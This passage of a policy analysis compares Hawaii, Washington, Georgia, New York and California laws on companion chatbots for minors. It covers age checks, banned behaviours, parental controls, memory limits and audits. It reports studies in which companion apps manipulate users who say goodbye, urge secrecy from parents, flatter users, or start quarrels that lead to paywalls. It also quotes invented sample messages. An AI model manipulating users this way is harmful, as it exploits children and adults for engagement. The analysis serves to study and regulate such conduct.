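The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects even to the signal. In *A.B. 1856*, Alajaji (2026) wrote for the group that "No one should have to provide or verify their age to access the internet". The group dropped its opposition to AB 1856 only after legislators removed browsers and websites from the bill and kept an exemption for open-source developers. It still considers AB 1043 a risk to privacy and security and doubts that the law is constitutional.

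The office of Senator Padilla, the sponsor of Adam's Law, calls the signal "privacy protective". It is more private than uploading a passport, since it contains no name or birth date, but that doesn't answer the objection that people should not have to state their age at all. In CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), business groups welcomed the signal because companies would not have to build a second system for estimating age.

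Companies could also check fewer people's ages. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged New York to have social media companies turn restricted features off by default and check a user's age only when the user asks to turn them on. Article 48 permits this design. But its restricted features include remembering personal matters for more than 12 hours, so most adults who want a companion would probably still need a check. EPIC also suggested to California that an account more than ten years old should count as proof that its holder is an adult. That would exempt many social media users from a check but hardly any companion chatbot users, since few of these products are that old.

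Inferring age from conversations instead of checking documents can also be intrusive, because the operator has to scan what people tell their companion about school, family and sex. Georgia's "should have known" standard gives operators a reason to scan adults' conversations as well as children's.

### How often age estimates are wrong

Face-based age estimation passes some minors as adults and flags some adults as possible minors. Operators can reduce the number of minors who pass by setting the pass mark above 18. Regula, a company that sells identity checks, says a pass mark of 25 is common for an age limit of 18. Anyone who looks younger than 25 then needs a second check.

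The US standards institute NIST tests these systems on photographs. In its May 2026 results, the best system wrongly passed 1.7% of minors (plus or minus one percentage point) at a pass mark of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

At that rate, if 10,000 of a companion chatbot's 100,000 users are minors, the system would miss 170 of them, or between 70 and 270 allowing for the margin of error. The number of adults it restricts depends on how many of the other 90,000 users look younger than 25. The table uses three assumed shares of adults who look that young, not published error rates.

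| Adults who appear under 25 (assumed) | Adults restricted | Minors restricted | Minors missed | Minors as a share of those restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 9,830 | 170 | 52% |
| 20% | 18,000 | 9,830 | 170 | 35% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 9,830 | 170 | 27% |

A companion chatbot with many students among its users could easily be in the last row. A second check would lift the restrictions on most of these adults. If four in five of the 18,000 in the middle row proved their age, 3,600 would remain restricted, for example because they had no suitable document or didn't want to show one. A flag from such a system would also not give a Hawaii operator reasonable certainty, because about two-thirds of the people flagged in the middle row are adults.

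New York's rules limit only the first kind of error, passing minors as adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* lists the maximum share of minors a method may pass as adults at each age: 0.1% up to age 7, 1% from 8 to 13, 2% at 14 and 15, 8% at 16 and 15% at 17. If the 10,000 minors were spread evenly from age 13 to 17, a method with these error rates would pass 560 of them as adults, including 300 aged 17.

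The rules require testers to measure how many adults a method wrongly rejects, and they let users appeal, but they don't limit the number of wrongful rejections. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticises the lack of a limit, saying it encourages operators to choose methods that reject more adults. It also questions the requirement that a method detect 98% of attempts at circumvention, since the result depends on which tricks the testers try.

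Results can be far worse than NIST's best figure. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reports that one algorithm NIST received in April 2026 judged most 16-year-olds in border photographs to be adults and made more errors for people with darker skin. The article also cites British government figures showing an average error of 4.6 years for girls from sub-Saharan Africa. With an error that large, the software could estimate a 17-year-old's age as 21 or 22, which would clear a pass mark of 18 but not one of 25.

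## Limits on how chatbots treat minors in Hawaii, Washington and Georgia

An operator that knows a user is a minor, or meets the state's lower standard of knowledge, has to restrict how its chatbot behaves towards that user. Hawaii's Act 248 has five such restrictions. Washington's HB 2225 covers two kinds of sexual content and eight "manipulative engagement techniques", and Georgia's SB 540 lists 14 behaviours. The table groups these restrictions, and a dash means the law doesn't mention the behaviour.

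| Behaviour | Act 248 | HB 2225 | SB 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Explicit images; direct statements that the user should engage in explicit conduct; sexual comments on the user's body or appearance | "Sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue" | Explicit images; suggestions of sexual conduct; sexual objectification; a simulated sexual relationship |
| Romance | – | "Mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds" | A simulated romantic relationship with the minor; role-play of an adult-minor romance |
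| Unpredictable rewards | "Points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals", if meant to increase engagement | – | "Variable or unpredictable rewards intended to increase engagement" |
| Discouraging the user from leaving | Any "outputs to discourage disengagement" | Simulated distress; discouraging breaks; prompts to return | Simulated distress; discouraging breaks; prompts to return |
| Secrecy | – | Encouraging minors to "withhold information" from parents or other trusted adults | Encouraging the minor to "keep secrets" from trusted adults |
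| Isolation | – | Promoting isolation from family or friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot | Encouraging "social isolation or exclusive reliance" |
| Excessive praise | – | If designed to foster attachment or prolong use | If designed to deepen attachment or prolong use |
| Pressure to spend | – | Spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | The same |

Washington and Georgia require only "reasonable measures" against everything in their columns. An earlier draft of Washington's law would have required operators to "prohibit the use of" the manipulative techniques outright. If a chatbot in either state still sends a bad message, the operator can defend itself by showing how it trained, filtered and tested the chatbot. Hawaii's rules for minors apply the "reasonable measures" standard only to sexual content.

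Washington's statute bans manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, "including" eight that it names, so the state could also object to a technique that isn't on the list. Georgia's second list refers to "the following techniques" but also uses "including", so it is unclear whether that list is complete.

### Sexual content and romance

Hawaii's sexual-content rules do not cover most written erotica. If a 15-year-old and a companion chatbot write a sex scene together, each playing a character, the scene could be lawful under Act 248. The chatbot produces no image, a narrated scene is not clearly a "direct" statement that the user should do anything, and remarks about a character's body may not count as remarks about the user's. The same scene is sexually explicit content under Washington's law and probably simulates a sexual relationship with the minor under Georgia's.

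Georgia and Hawaii also treat hints differently. "I wish you were in my bed tonight" suggests sexual conduct, which is enough in Georgia, but a Hawaii prosecutor would have to argue that it is a direct statement. Hawaii also takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal law on child sexual abuse material, which covers acts such as intercourse and masturbation but not kissing.

Role-play is common in what young people type to chatbots. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. Sexual role-play appeared in 15% of the 42,355 records and romantic role-play in 8%, where each record covers everything one child typed into one app on one day. Both were relatively more common among younger users. The figures don't show what share of children role-play,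 because heavy users contribute more records. The data also include only the children's side of each conversation.

Washington's "suggestive dialogue" is the hardest of these phrases for an engineer to turn into a filter, because the statute doesn't define it. A cautious filter could easily block sex education. Maheux and colleagues put "What is a condom?" in the same category as a request for a naked picture. That grouping makes sense for a study of topics, but a chatbot that refused to answer the condom question would withhold health information that none of the three laws restricts.

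Act 248 allows chatbots to engage in romance with minors if there is no sexual content, while Washington and Georgia restrict both romantic and sexual content. In Hawaii, a companion could tell a 14-year-old every night that she is the love of its life without breaking any of the act's rules for minors, as long as it let her leave when she wanted to. Megan Garcia's complaint about her son's death alleges a romantic and sexual relationship, and Hawaii's rules for minors would cover only the sexual part.

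This gap affects many users. More than a third of teenagers who had used chatbots did so for romantic companionship, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, which draws on the survey that also asked about encouragement to self-harm. In Reddit posts analysed in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, some users complained that their companions had drifted into romantic or sexual roles uninvited.

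An operator in Washington or Georgia has to stop that drift and also make the companion refuse when a teenager asks it to be her boyfriend. The companion doesn't have to refuse to help her rehearse Juliet's lines for a school play, because reading a part is not a romantic partnership with the user. It is difficult to tell the two apart when a role-play lasts for weeks.

### Unpredictable rewards

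Hawaii's ban on rewards applies only if the operator meant them to encourage more engagement. A prosecutor has to prove that intent, and also that the operator gave a minor points or something similar at unpredictable intervals. The best evidence of intent would be internal, such as a design document or an experiment comparing session lengths with and without the rewards. An operator could answer that it meant the points to encourage something else, such as finishing homework.

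An operator can avoid Hawaii's rule by making rewards predictable. A badge after every tenth conversation is lawful there even if its only purpose is to keep a child chatting. A daily gift of random size is probably lawful too, because it arrives on schedule. Georgia bans "variable" rewards as well as unpredictable ones, so its rule would cover the gift, but only if the operator intended to increase engagement. Washington has no rule on rewards, but the state might use the open-ended part of its ban to object to a reward that the companion presents as a sign of affection.

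### Discouraging a user from leaving

Act 248 is strictest about messages that keep a minor in the conversation. Under the act, an operator shall "not allow" the companion to generate outputs to discourage disengagement. The act's preceding paragraph mentions intent and the following one mentions reasonable measures, but this provision mentions neither. A court would probably conclude that legislators left both out on purpose. On that reading, one such message to one minor is a breach, however hard the operator tried to prevent it.

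Operators have two arguments against this. The first is that "to discourage" could mean "for the purpose of discouraging", and a language model arguably has no purposes. The second is that an operator does not "allow" a message it tried to block. The second argument is better, but it would turn the ban into a requirement to take reasonable measures, which the legislature included only in the statute's next paragraph.

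The difference matters because filters aren't perfect. Suppose known minors say goodbye to a companion 10,000 times a day, and without a filter the model would answer a quarter of those goodbyes with a plea to stay. A filter that blocks 99% of the pleas still lets 25 through each day. That filter is good evidence of reasonable measures in Washington or Georgia, but each of the 25 messages may be a breach in Hawaii.

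The safest design under Hawaii's law is to send a fixed, friendly goodbye instead of letting the model write one. But the software must first recognise that the user is leaving, even when she doesn't say goodbye and writes something like "mum's calling me for dinner". The operator would also have to filter ordinary replies, because a companion can discourage a user from leaving before she says she wants to.

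Hawaii's ban on outputs that discourage disengagement has no exception for emergencies. Read literally, it covers a reply that begs a suicidal 16-year-old to keep talking after he writes that he is logging off for good. A court would be very unlikely to penalise that reply, especially because the act also requires a crisis protocol. Engineers can reduce the conflict by writing a crisis reply that urges the user to contact 988 or someone nearby instead of staying with the chatbot.

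Washington's and Georgia's laws describe the restricted conduct in more detail than Hawaii's. Both cover a chatbot that simulates loneliness or guilt when a user tries to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account, and Georgia's includes when a user tries to disable notifications. Both also restrict prompts to return for companionship, such as a notification the next morning that reads "I miss you". Hawaii's ban may not cover that notification, because the user has already left the conversation.

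### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

The main evidence on these tactics comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, one of whom is at Harvard Business School. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas explains that goodbyes matter commercially because they signal that a user is about to leave an app that earns money from engagement.

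The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two people classified them.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
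| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The paper's abstract gives 43%, but the counts for each app support the lower figure. The abstract also calls the farewells real, although GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion can say goodbye without manipulation.

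To test whether the tactics work, an experiment had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
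|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretended physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "Leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claim to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five differences from the neutral goodbye were statistically significant. Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at something the user would miss, while anger led people to send more messages in response to all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. The researchers read 250 conversations in full, all of which continued after the farewell, and in about three-quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many participants were polite to the chatbot even while it tried to keep them from leaving.

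A second experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. In a third, people who read the manipulative replies were more inclined to give up an app that pretended to restrain them or claimed to need them, but not one that hinted it had more to say. Market pressure may therefore discourage the crudest tactics but not the most effective one. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing this tactic, though participants in his own research rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

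The experiments are good evidence that one sentence from a chatbot can delay a user's exit, but the delay was usually less than two minutes, and the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye. The participants were all adults who had just started using the chatbot. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, as the researchers had expected after so little time with it.

Teenagers with long attachments to a companion may react differently. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users felt guilt or obligation towards a companion even though they knew it was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the sample can't show how common such feelings are. But it suggests that a companion's claim to need the user could be more powerful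 after six months than after 15 minutes.

Other studies also report that chatbots manipulate minors. In the Florida Atlantic University survey, about 23% of teenagers said that a chatbot had manipulated or pressured them, and 13-year-olds reported several kinds of harm more often than older teenagers. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action (2025) had adults chat with Character.ai bots for 50 hours through accounts registered to children, and reported a pattern of "deeply concerning" behaviour. Neither source measured how much longer minors kept chatting as a result.

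### Secrecy, isolation, praise and spending

Act 248 has no rule on any of these four behaviours, although the legislature expressed concern in its findings about grooming, "emotional reinforcement" and simulated attachment. Hawaii's prosecutors could use the act's ban on discouraging disengagement in some cases. If a girl says she is leaving for a party and the companion replies that her friends don't really like her, the reply both isolates her and discourages her from leaving the chat. The same remark would probably be lawful under the act if she had not been about to leave.

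*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, gives examples of manipulation by companion chatbots, drawn from chat logs, interviews and the researchers' own tests. One chatbot offered to help a user persuade her parents to leave town, and another suggested running away because parents "always get in the way". When a user worried about a nine o'clock curfew, a romantic companion answered that "just a few more minutes won't hurt". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate types of manipulation, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

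Operators need to implement the secrecy rules carefully, because some secrets protect children. A gay teenager may not be ready to tell his parents, and a girl whose father hits her may need to call a helpline without his knowing. A chatbot that supports either of them is arguably encouraging a minor to keep something from a parent. An operator in Washington has a good answer, since the statute covers manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot. Georgia's secrecy rule has no such limit. An operator there could argue that an abusive father isn't a "trusted adult", but the text names a parent first and seems to treat every parent as one. The better defence is that reasonable measures don't include blocking advice that keeps a child safe.

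Praise is even harder to regulate with a filter. Neither Washington nor Georgia specifies how much is excessive, and the Reason Foundation objected to this kind of vagueness before HB 2225 passed. Both laws also cover only praise "designed" to create attachment or prolong use. Flattery often comes from training a model on the replies that users prefer, without anyone intending to make teenagers dependent. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the company had measured how praise affected session length and then kept the version with more flattery.

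The spending rules depend on how the companion presents the purchase. Both states' rules cover "Upgrade, or I'll forget you," but they don't cover a shop that sells virtual coats for the companion unless the companion makes buying one a condition of its affection. Hiniker and colleagues describe a less obvious method. Users said that companions started arguments with them, which used up their free messages and left them facing a paywall in the middle of a quarrel. If the payment screen mentions only a message limit, the operator can argue that nobody framed the purchase as necessary to the relationship, and the state would answer that the quarrel framed it that way.

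### Four test messages

In these invented examples, a companion chatbot messages a user whom its operator knows to be 15. It sends the first two messages just after she says goodnight. "Covered" means that a Washington or Georgia operator breaks the law if it lacked reasonable measures to prevent the message.

| Message | Act 248 | HB 2225 | SB 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaving already? I'll be lonely without you." | Breach | Covered | Covered |
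| "Before you go, there's something I've never told anyone." | Breach | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| "You're my girlfriend now. Your mum doesn't need to know." | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| "Surprise! Here are 50 hearts. More could arrive any minute." | Breach if meant to increase engagement | Probably not covered | Covered if meant to increase engagement |

The second message uses the tactic that kept adults longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, which is also the tactic that Washington's and Georgia's laws cover least clearly. Because the message expresses no loneliness or guilt, the state would have to argue that it is a statement designed to discourage breaks, and the operator would reply that going to bed isn't a break. Hawaii's short rule avoids this dispute because it covers any method of discouraging a user from leaving.

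The third message might alarm a parent more than any of the others. Washington's and Georgia's rules for minors cover it, but Hawaii's don't. A single filter based on Hawaii's list would let it through in all three states, while one based on Washington's or Georgia's list might miss the second message.

### Tools for parents

Hawaii and Georgia require operators to offer tools for managing a minor's screen time and account settings. Washington doesn't require these tools and relies entirely on notices and limits on the chatbot's behaviour.

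| Question | Act 248 | SB 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the tools? | Users "and their parents and guardians" | "A minor or parent" |
| What must they control? | Screen time and account settings | Screen time and account settings, including privacy, notifications, engagement features, safety settings and relationship simulation |

Because Hawaii's law uses "and", an operator must provide the tools for both the child and the parents. In Georgia, an operator could argue that "or" lets it give the tools only to the child, though this would defeat much of their purpose. Georgia's law also defines "parental controls", with usage limits and transparency tools as examples, but never uses the term in its rules.

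The most important tool Georgia requires lets a parent or minor disable or restrict "relationship-simulation features, if any". Every companion chatbot covered by Georgia's law has such features, because the law's definition includes simulating a relationship. Operators therefore need to build a second mode in which the chatbot still answers questions but no longer acts as a friend. In Hawaii, by contrast, an operator can comply with a daily time limit and a settings page.

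Neither law specifies whose choice prevails if a parent sets a one-hour limit and the child changes it to five hours. An operator that lets the child override the parent arguably still provides the tools, but a regulator could question whether the parent can "manage" anything. Neither law explains how an operator should check that someone is a parent, or requires operators to let parents read conversations.

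Parental controls help only if parents use them well, and access to them doesn't by itself prevent sexual role-play. All the children in Maheux and colleagues' study had a commercial parental monitoring app on their devices, yet sexual role-play appeared in 15% of the records. This doesn't show that monitoring fails, because parents who were already worried may have been more likely to install the app.

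## The stricter rules for minors in New York and California

New York's Article 48 and California's Adam's Law restrict what a chatbot can output to minors, as the laws of Hawaii, Washington and Georgia do, but they also regulate how the product works. Article 48 limits the use of what a child told the chatbot earlier. Adam's Law also limits memory, caps the time a child can spend chatting, and requires safety evaluations before release and audits afterward.

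### Article 48's twelve banned features

From 1 January 2027, a New York operator may not provide "unsafe AI companion features" to a user it knows is a minor, or to anyone whose age it hasn't properly checked. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), the text of Article 48, lists twelve such features. The examples in the table are invented.

| Paragraph | Banned feature | Example |
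|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional human, is alive or has human emotions | "I was nervous on my first day too." |
| (b) | Stating or implying a personal relationship, a professional relationship or a position of authority | "I'm your tutor." |
| (c) | Outputs framed as personal opinions or emotional appeals, prompted or not | "*Macbeth* is my favourite." |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | "You're the cleverest person I talk to." |
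| (e) | Unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions | "You seem sad today." |
| (f) | Using health or personal information from more than 12 hours earlier or from any previous session | "Is your stomach better than yesterday?" |
| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | "I'm as conscious as you are." |
| (h) | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors | None until the attorney general adds them by regulation |
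| (i) | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | "Skipping dinner again? Well done." |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy about the chatbot, isolation, or not seeking help | "Let's keep these chats between us." |
| (k) | Optimising engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | A crisis message held back to keep a child chatting |
| (l) | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material, including descriptions | A written sex scene |

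Hardly anyone defends the features in paragraphs (i), (j) and (l). Much of the dispute is about paragraphs (a) to (f), which cover ordinary conversation. Paragraph (e) bans one of the traits that New York's first law uses to define an AI companion. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) credits this point to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Paragraph (a) has no exception for teaching or drama. If a history app lets a pupil interview Abraham Lincoln, its replies suggest that the chatbot is a real human being. An operator's argument that a labelled role-play deceives nobody would be weak, because the paragraph also covers fictional characters, whom nobody takes for real people.

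The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts these outright bans with other states' "reasonable measures". New York's list applies to design features that generate the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction, so the state could treat one flattering reply as a breach. An operator would argue that a stray reply isn't a "design feature", especially if it designed the product to avoid such replies. That is a fair reading, but the article doesn't settle the point.

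### Opinions and flattery

The ban on opinions applies to outputs "framed as" the chatbot's own, so the wording matters. "The first essay states its argument sooner" is probably lawful, while "I prefer the first essay" is not, even if the pupil asked which one the chatbot liked. An operator can instruct its model to avoid the first person and filter out phrases such as "I think". But a crude filter would also remove expressions of doubt about facts, such as "I think the answer is 12, but check it", and make the chatbot sound more certain than it should.

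Flattery is harder to define. The word ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise, so "All five answers are correct" probably isn't flattery if it's true. The Future of Privacy Forum's test case, as Brinsa reports it, is a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be encouragement or flattery. Either way, the statement may violate paragraph (a), because pride is a human emotion.

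Sycophancy usually means a model's tendency to agree with users in order to please them. A filter can't recognise it from the wording alone, because the same reply agreeing with a pupil about when the French Revolution began is sycophantic if she insists on 1799 and correct if she insists on 1789. The operator would have to test whether its model sticks to true answers under pressure, and no such test can guarantee that it always will.

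### Memory after twelve hours

Paragraph (f) restricts a chatbot's use of information about a user's health, well-being or "matters personal to the user". The chatbot may not use this information after twelve hours in the same session, or at all once the session ends, even if the user returns ten minutes later. The article doesn't define a session, so an operator could try to stretch one across a whole day, but the twelve-hour limit would still apply.

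Brinsa points out that the rule restricts the use of personal content from old conversations but not its storage. An operator may keep the conversations for the user to reread, as long as the model doesn't draw on that content. In practice, engineers have to separate saved transcripts from the text the model receives with each new message.

Paragraph (f) has no exception for safety. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The paragraph may bar the chatbot from using the earlier message to warn her. The operator could give everyone a general warning about peanuts, or let a parent enter the allergy on a separate settings page, since the paragraph covers only information "acquired from the user".

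A more serious case is a 15-year-old who writes on Monday that he wants to die and asks on Tuesday how many of his mother's tablets are dangerous. Monday's message is information about his mental health from an earlier session. An operator could argue that a separate safety system that uses this message, but never shapes the chatbot's friendly replies, isn't a companion feature. A court would probably want to accept that argument, but the legislature should have written the exception into the law.

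### A homework helper with memory

Suppose a homework chatbot remembers Maya, a 14-year-old New Yorker, and can chat about anything. Article 48's exception for narrow tools doesn't cover it, so the operator has to change much of how the chatbot behaves. The last column assumes that Adam's Law also covers the chatbot, which is uncertain for school software.

| Current behaviour | Change under Article 48 | Change under Adam's Law |
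|---|---|---|
| "Hi Maya, I'm your tutor!" | Introduces itself as an AI tool | None, if it also gives the AI notice |
| "Brilliant, you're a natural!" | "All five answers are correct." | Keeps praise in proportion |
| "I like your first introduction best." | "The first introduction is clearer." | None |
| Asks, unprompted, if she is worried about Friday's test | Waits for her to raise it | Must not encourage her to rely on it for emotional support |
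| Recalls that she has dyslexia | Asks again each session | Keeps only what her educational settings need, unless a parent turns memory on |
| Recalls that she got fractions wrong on Tuesday | Safest to stop | The same |
| Plays Abraham Lincoln | Describes or quotes him | Probably none if it clearly labels the role |

Most of the New York changes concern wording, and a well-instructed model can probably make them without teaching any worse. The memory changes would affect teaching more, because a tutor that doesn't keep a record of a pupil's mistakes can't easily plan her next lesson. The operator could argue that a score in fractions isn't a "matter personal to the user". To accommodate dyslexia, the operator could let Maya choose short sentences as a display setting and store only that choice, without recording why she made it.

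### Whether Hochul signed the bill as passed

A New York governor cannot change a bill by signing it, so Hochul signed the text that both houses had passed. She can, however, agree with legislative leaders on amendments to the new law in the next session. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) mentioned these "chapter amendments" as one of her options. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group, urged her to sign the bill "as passed".

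Governor Hochul had used such amendments a year earlier for the RAISE Act, a law on the largest AI models. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), her approval message recorded an agreement with the legislature that considerably narrowed the law.

There are weak signs that something similar might have happened with Article 48. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog report, notes that the Senate's web page lists an approval memo for the bill and that one news story gave 1 June 2027 as the start date. That date could reflect an agreed delay or a reporter's mistake. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Levy, LaCasse and Yanes, 2026) gives 1 January and mentions no amendments. Any amendment would need a new bill, and the legislature normally returns in the first week of January,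 after the law has taken effect. Operators should therefore prepare for 1 January and the text as passed.

### Risk assessments under Adam's Law

The final text of Adam's Law, approved on 10 September 2026 and reproduced by GovBuddy, requires an operator that admits children to assess the risks before it releases a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot. A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until an update materially changes its functions or performance. Since companies update their models often, that exemption probably won't last long for most products.

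The operator has to evaluate each "covered harm" that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy; and
- unlawful discrimination.

The "reasonable child" standard could exclude the children most at risk. For example, a companion's affectionate messages might do no harm to most 13-year-olds but make a few very anxious ones desperate whenever the companion is offline. The operator could argue that a reasonable child wouldn't suffer severe harm. A prosecutor would answer that a reasonable child can be anxious, and that the operator could foresee that lonely and anxious children would be among its most eager users.

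The assessment must summarise the results, explain the methods and cite the public benchmarks (standard tests) that the operator consulted. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. The operator must then take and document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it found. The law requires the operator to publish a "high-level" child safety policy, but not the assessment itself.

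An operator that bans children avoids nearly all of these requirements. It still has to follow the age rules, but it doesn't need a risk assessment, parental controls or an audit.

### Settings that only a parent can change

For every child user, the operator must by default:

- turn off "persistent conversational memory", the use of earlier conversations in later ones;
- turn off push notifications;
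- limit a continuous session to one hour; and
- limit the child's total time to two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots.

A parent may change each setting and may block access for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay as they are, so even a 17-year-old can't get more time or turn on the memory.

The default settings would therefore prevent a California child from having the 4-hour-10-minute session used earlier to count notices. But the law sets no minimum break between one-hour sessions, so a child might be able to return after a minute. The daily limit is harder to get around, although two hours on one company's app don't count towards the limit on another's.

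California's memory rule is less strict than New York's. It doesn't cover information needed to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences such as educational settings, so a California chatbot could remember the peanut allergy and the boy's message about wanting to die. For users aged 16 and 17, saved conversations they choose to resume don't count as memory unless the operator uses them to build a lasting profile. Another clause seems to allow memory to be on by default for this age group if the operator has effective safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with the general instruction to turn memory off, and a cautious operator would leave it off.

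### When an operator must alert a parent

If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child that it is doing so, unless notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child. Or it can give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline, in which case it doesn't have to notify a parent at this stage.

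The duty becomes stricter if the operator knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so. This clause doesn't require a linked account and, more worryingly, doesn't repeat the exception for children whom the alert would endanger.

That omission could hurt a girl who cuts herself because her father beats her, or a boy whose parents would throw him out if they learned he was gay. "Practicable" ordinarily means feasible rather than safe, though an operator might argue that a dangerous alert isn't practicable. The legislature should copy the exception into this clause.

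Even where the exception applies, an operator can use it only if the operator knows about the danger. It might know if the child has told the chatbot, and the memory rule allows it to keep that information for her safety, but many children won't have mentioned the danger.

Even with the second check in the earlier detection example, about three in ten alerted parents would receive a false alarm about suicide. The phrase "credible and imminent" gives operators a good reason to have a trained person review a case before notifying anyone.

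### Barred outputs and advertising

Adam's Law lists 14 kinds of output that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. Several, including those on romance, excessive praise, discouraging breaks and pressure to spend, resemble Washington's and Georgia's rules. Others go further, saying the chatbot must not claim to have emotions or consciousness, claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. It also must not try to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration and covered by federal health privacy law.

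California's rule is easier to follow than New York's because it covers only praise that is "disproportionate to the context". Saying "well done" after a hard exam is proportionate, but calling a child a genius for adding two numbers is not. California also does not ban opinions, and it expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

Operators may not sell children's personal information from the chatbot or use what a child reveals about herself in a chat to target advertisements at her. They may show labelled advertisements based on her age, rough location, device or stated interest in a product during the session. For example, an operator may show her an advertisement for shoes if she asks about running shoes, but not one that exploits her remark about hating her body.

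### Independent audits

An outside auditor must check whether the operator follows the law. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029 for chatbots already on the market and before launch for later ones. Audits are then required every two years, and before any substantial modification that the operator's assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The operator sends the attorney general a summary and publishes a shorter one. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential.

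Adam's Law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. If it doesn't, Adam's Law sets its own rules on auditors' independence, which bar an auditor from having a financial interest in the operator and forbid payment that depends on the audit's result.

Until 2032, an operator with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year must do the risk assessments but needs no independent audit. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, perhaps including those that, in De Freitas and colleagues' tests, sent messages pleading with users to stay. Audits would therefore apply mainly to large companies with general assistants.

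### The six-month gap in California

Adam's Law opens a gap in California's protection of known minors. Its first section deletes SB 243's rules for them and sets no later date for the deletion, which therefore takes effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties begin on 1 July. Unless another act restores the old rules, three duties lapse for 181 days:

- telling a known minor that the chatbot is AI;
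- reminding the minor every three hours to take a break; and
- taking reasonable measures against explicit images and direct statements that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct.

SB 243's rules for users of all ages still apply, so an operator needs a crisis protocol and must tell a child that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. The age rules also apply from January, but an operator that chooses to give everyone the protections for children seems to have nothing to do under them until those protections start in July.

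The gap looks like a drafting mistake. According to a California State Assembly analysis, TechNet, a technology trade group, had complained of overlap with SB 243, and deleting the old rules removed some of that overlap. Few operators are likely to remove working safeguards for half a year, particularly as Washington's law takes effect the day California's rules lapse. But children in California will have less protection from sexually explicit chatbots under state chatbot law in March 2027 than in December 2026.

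### The case for each law

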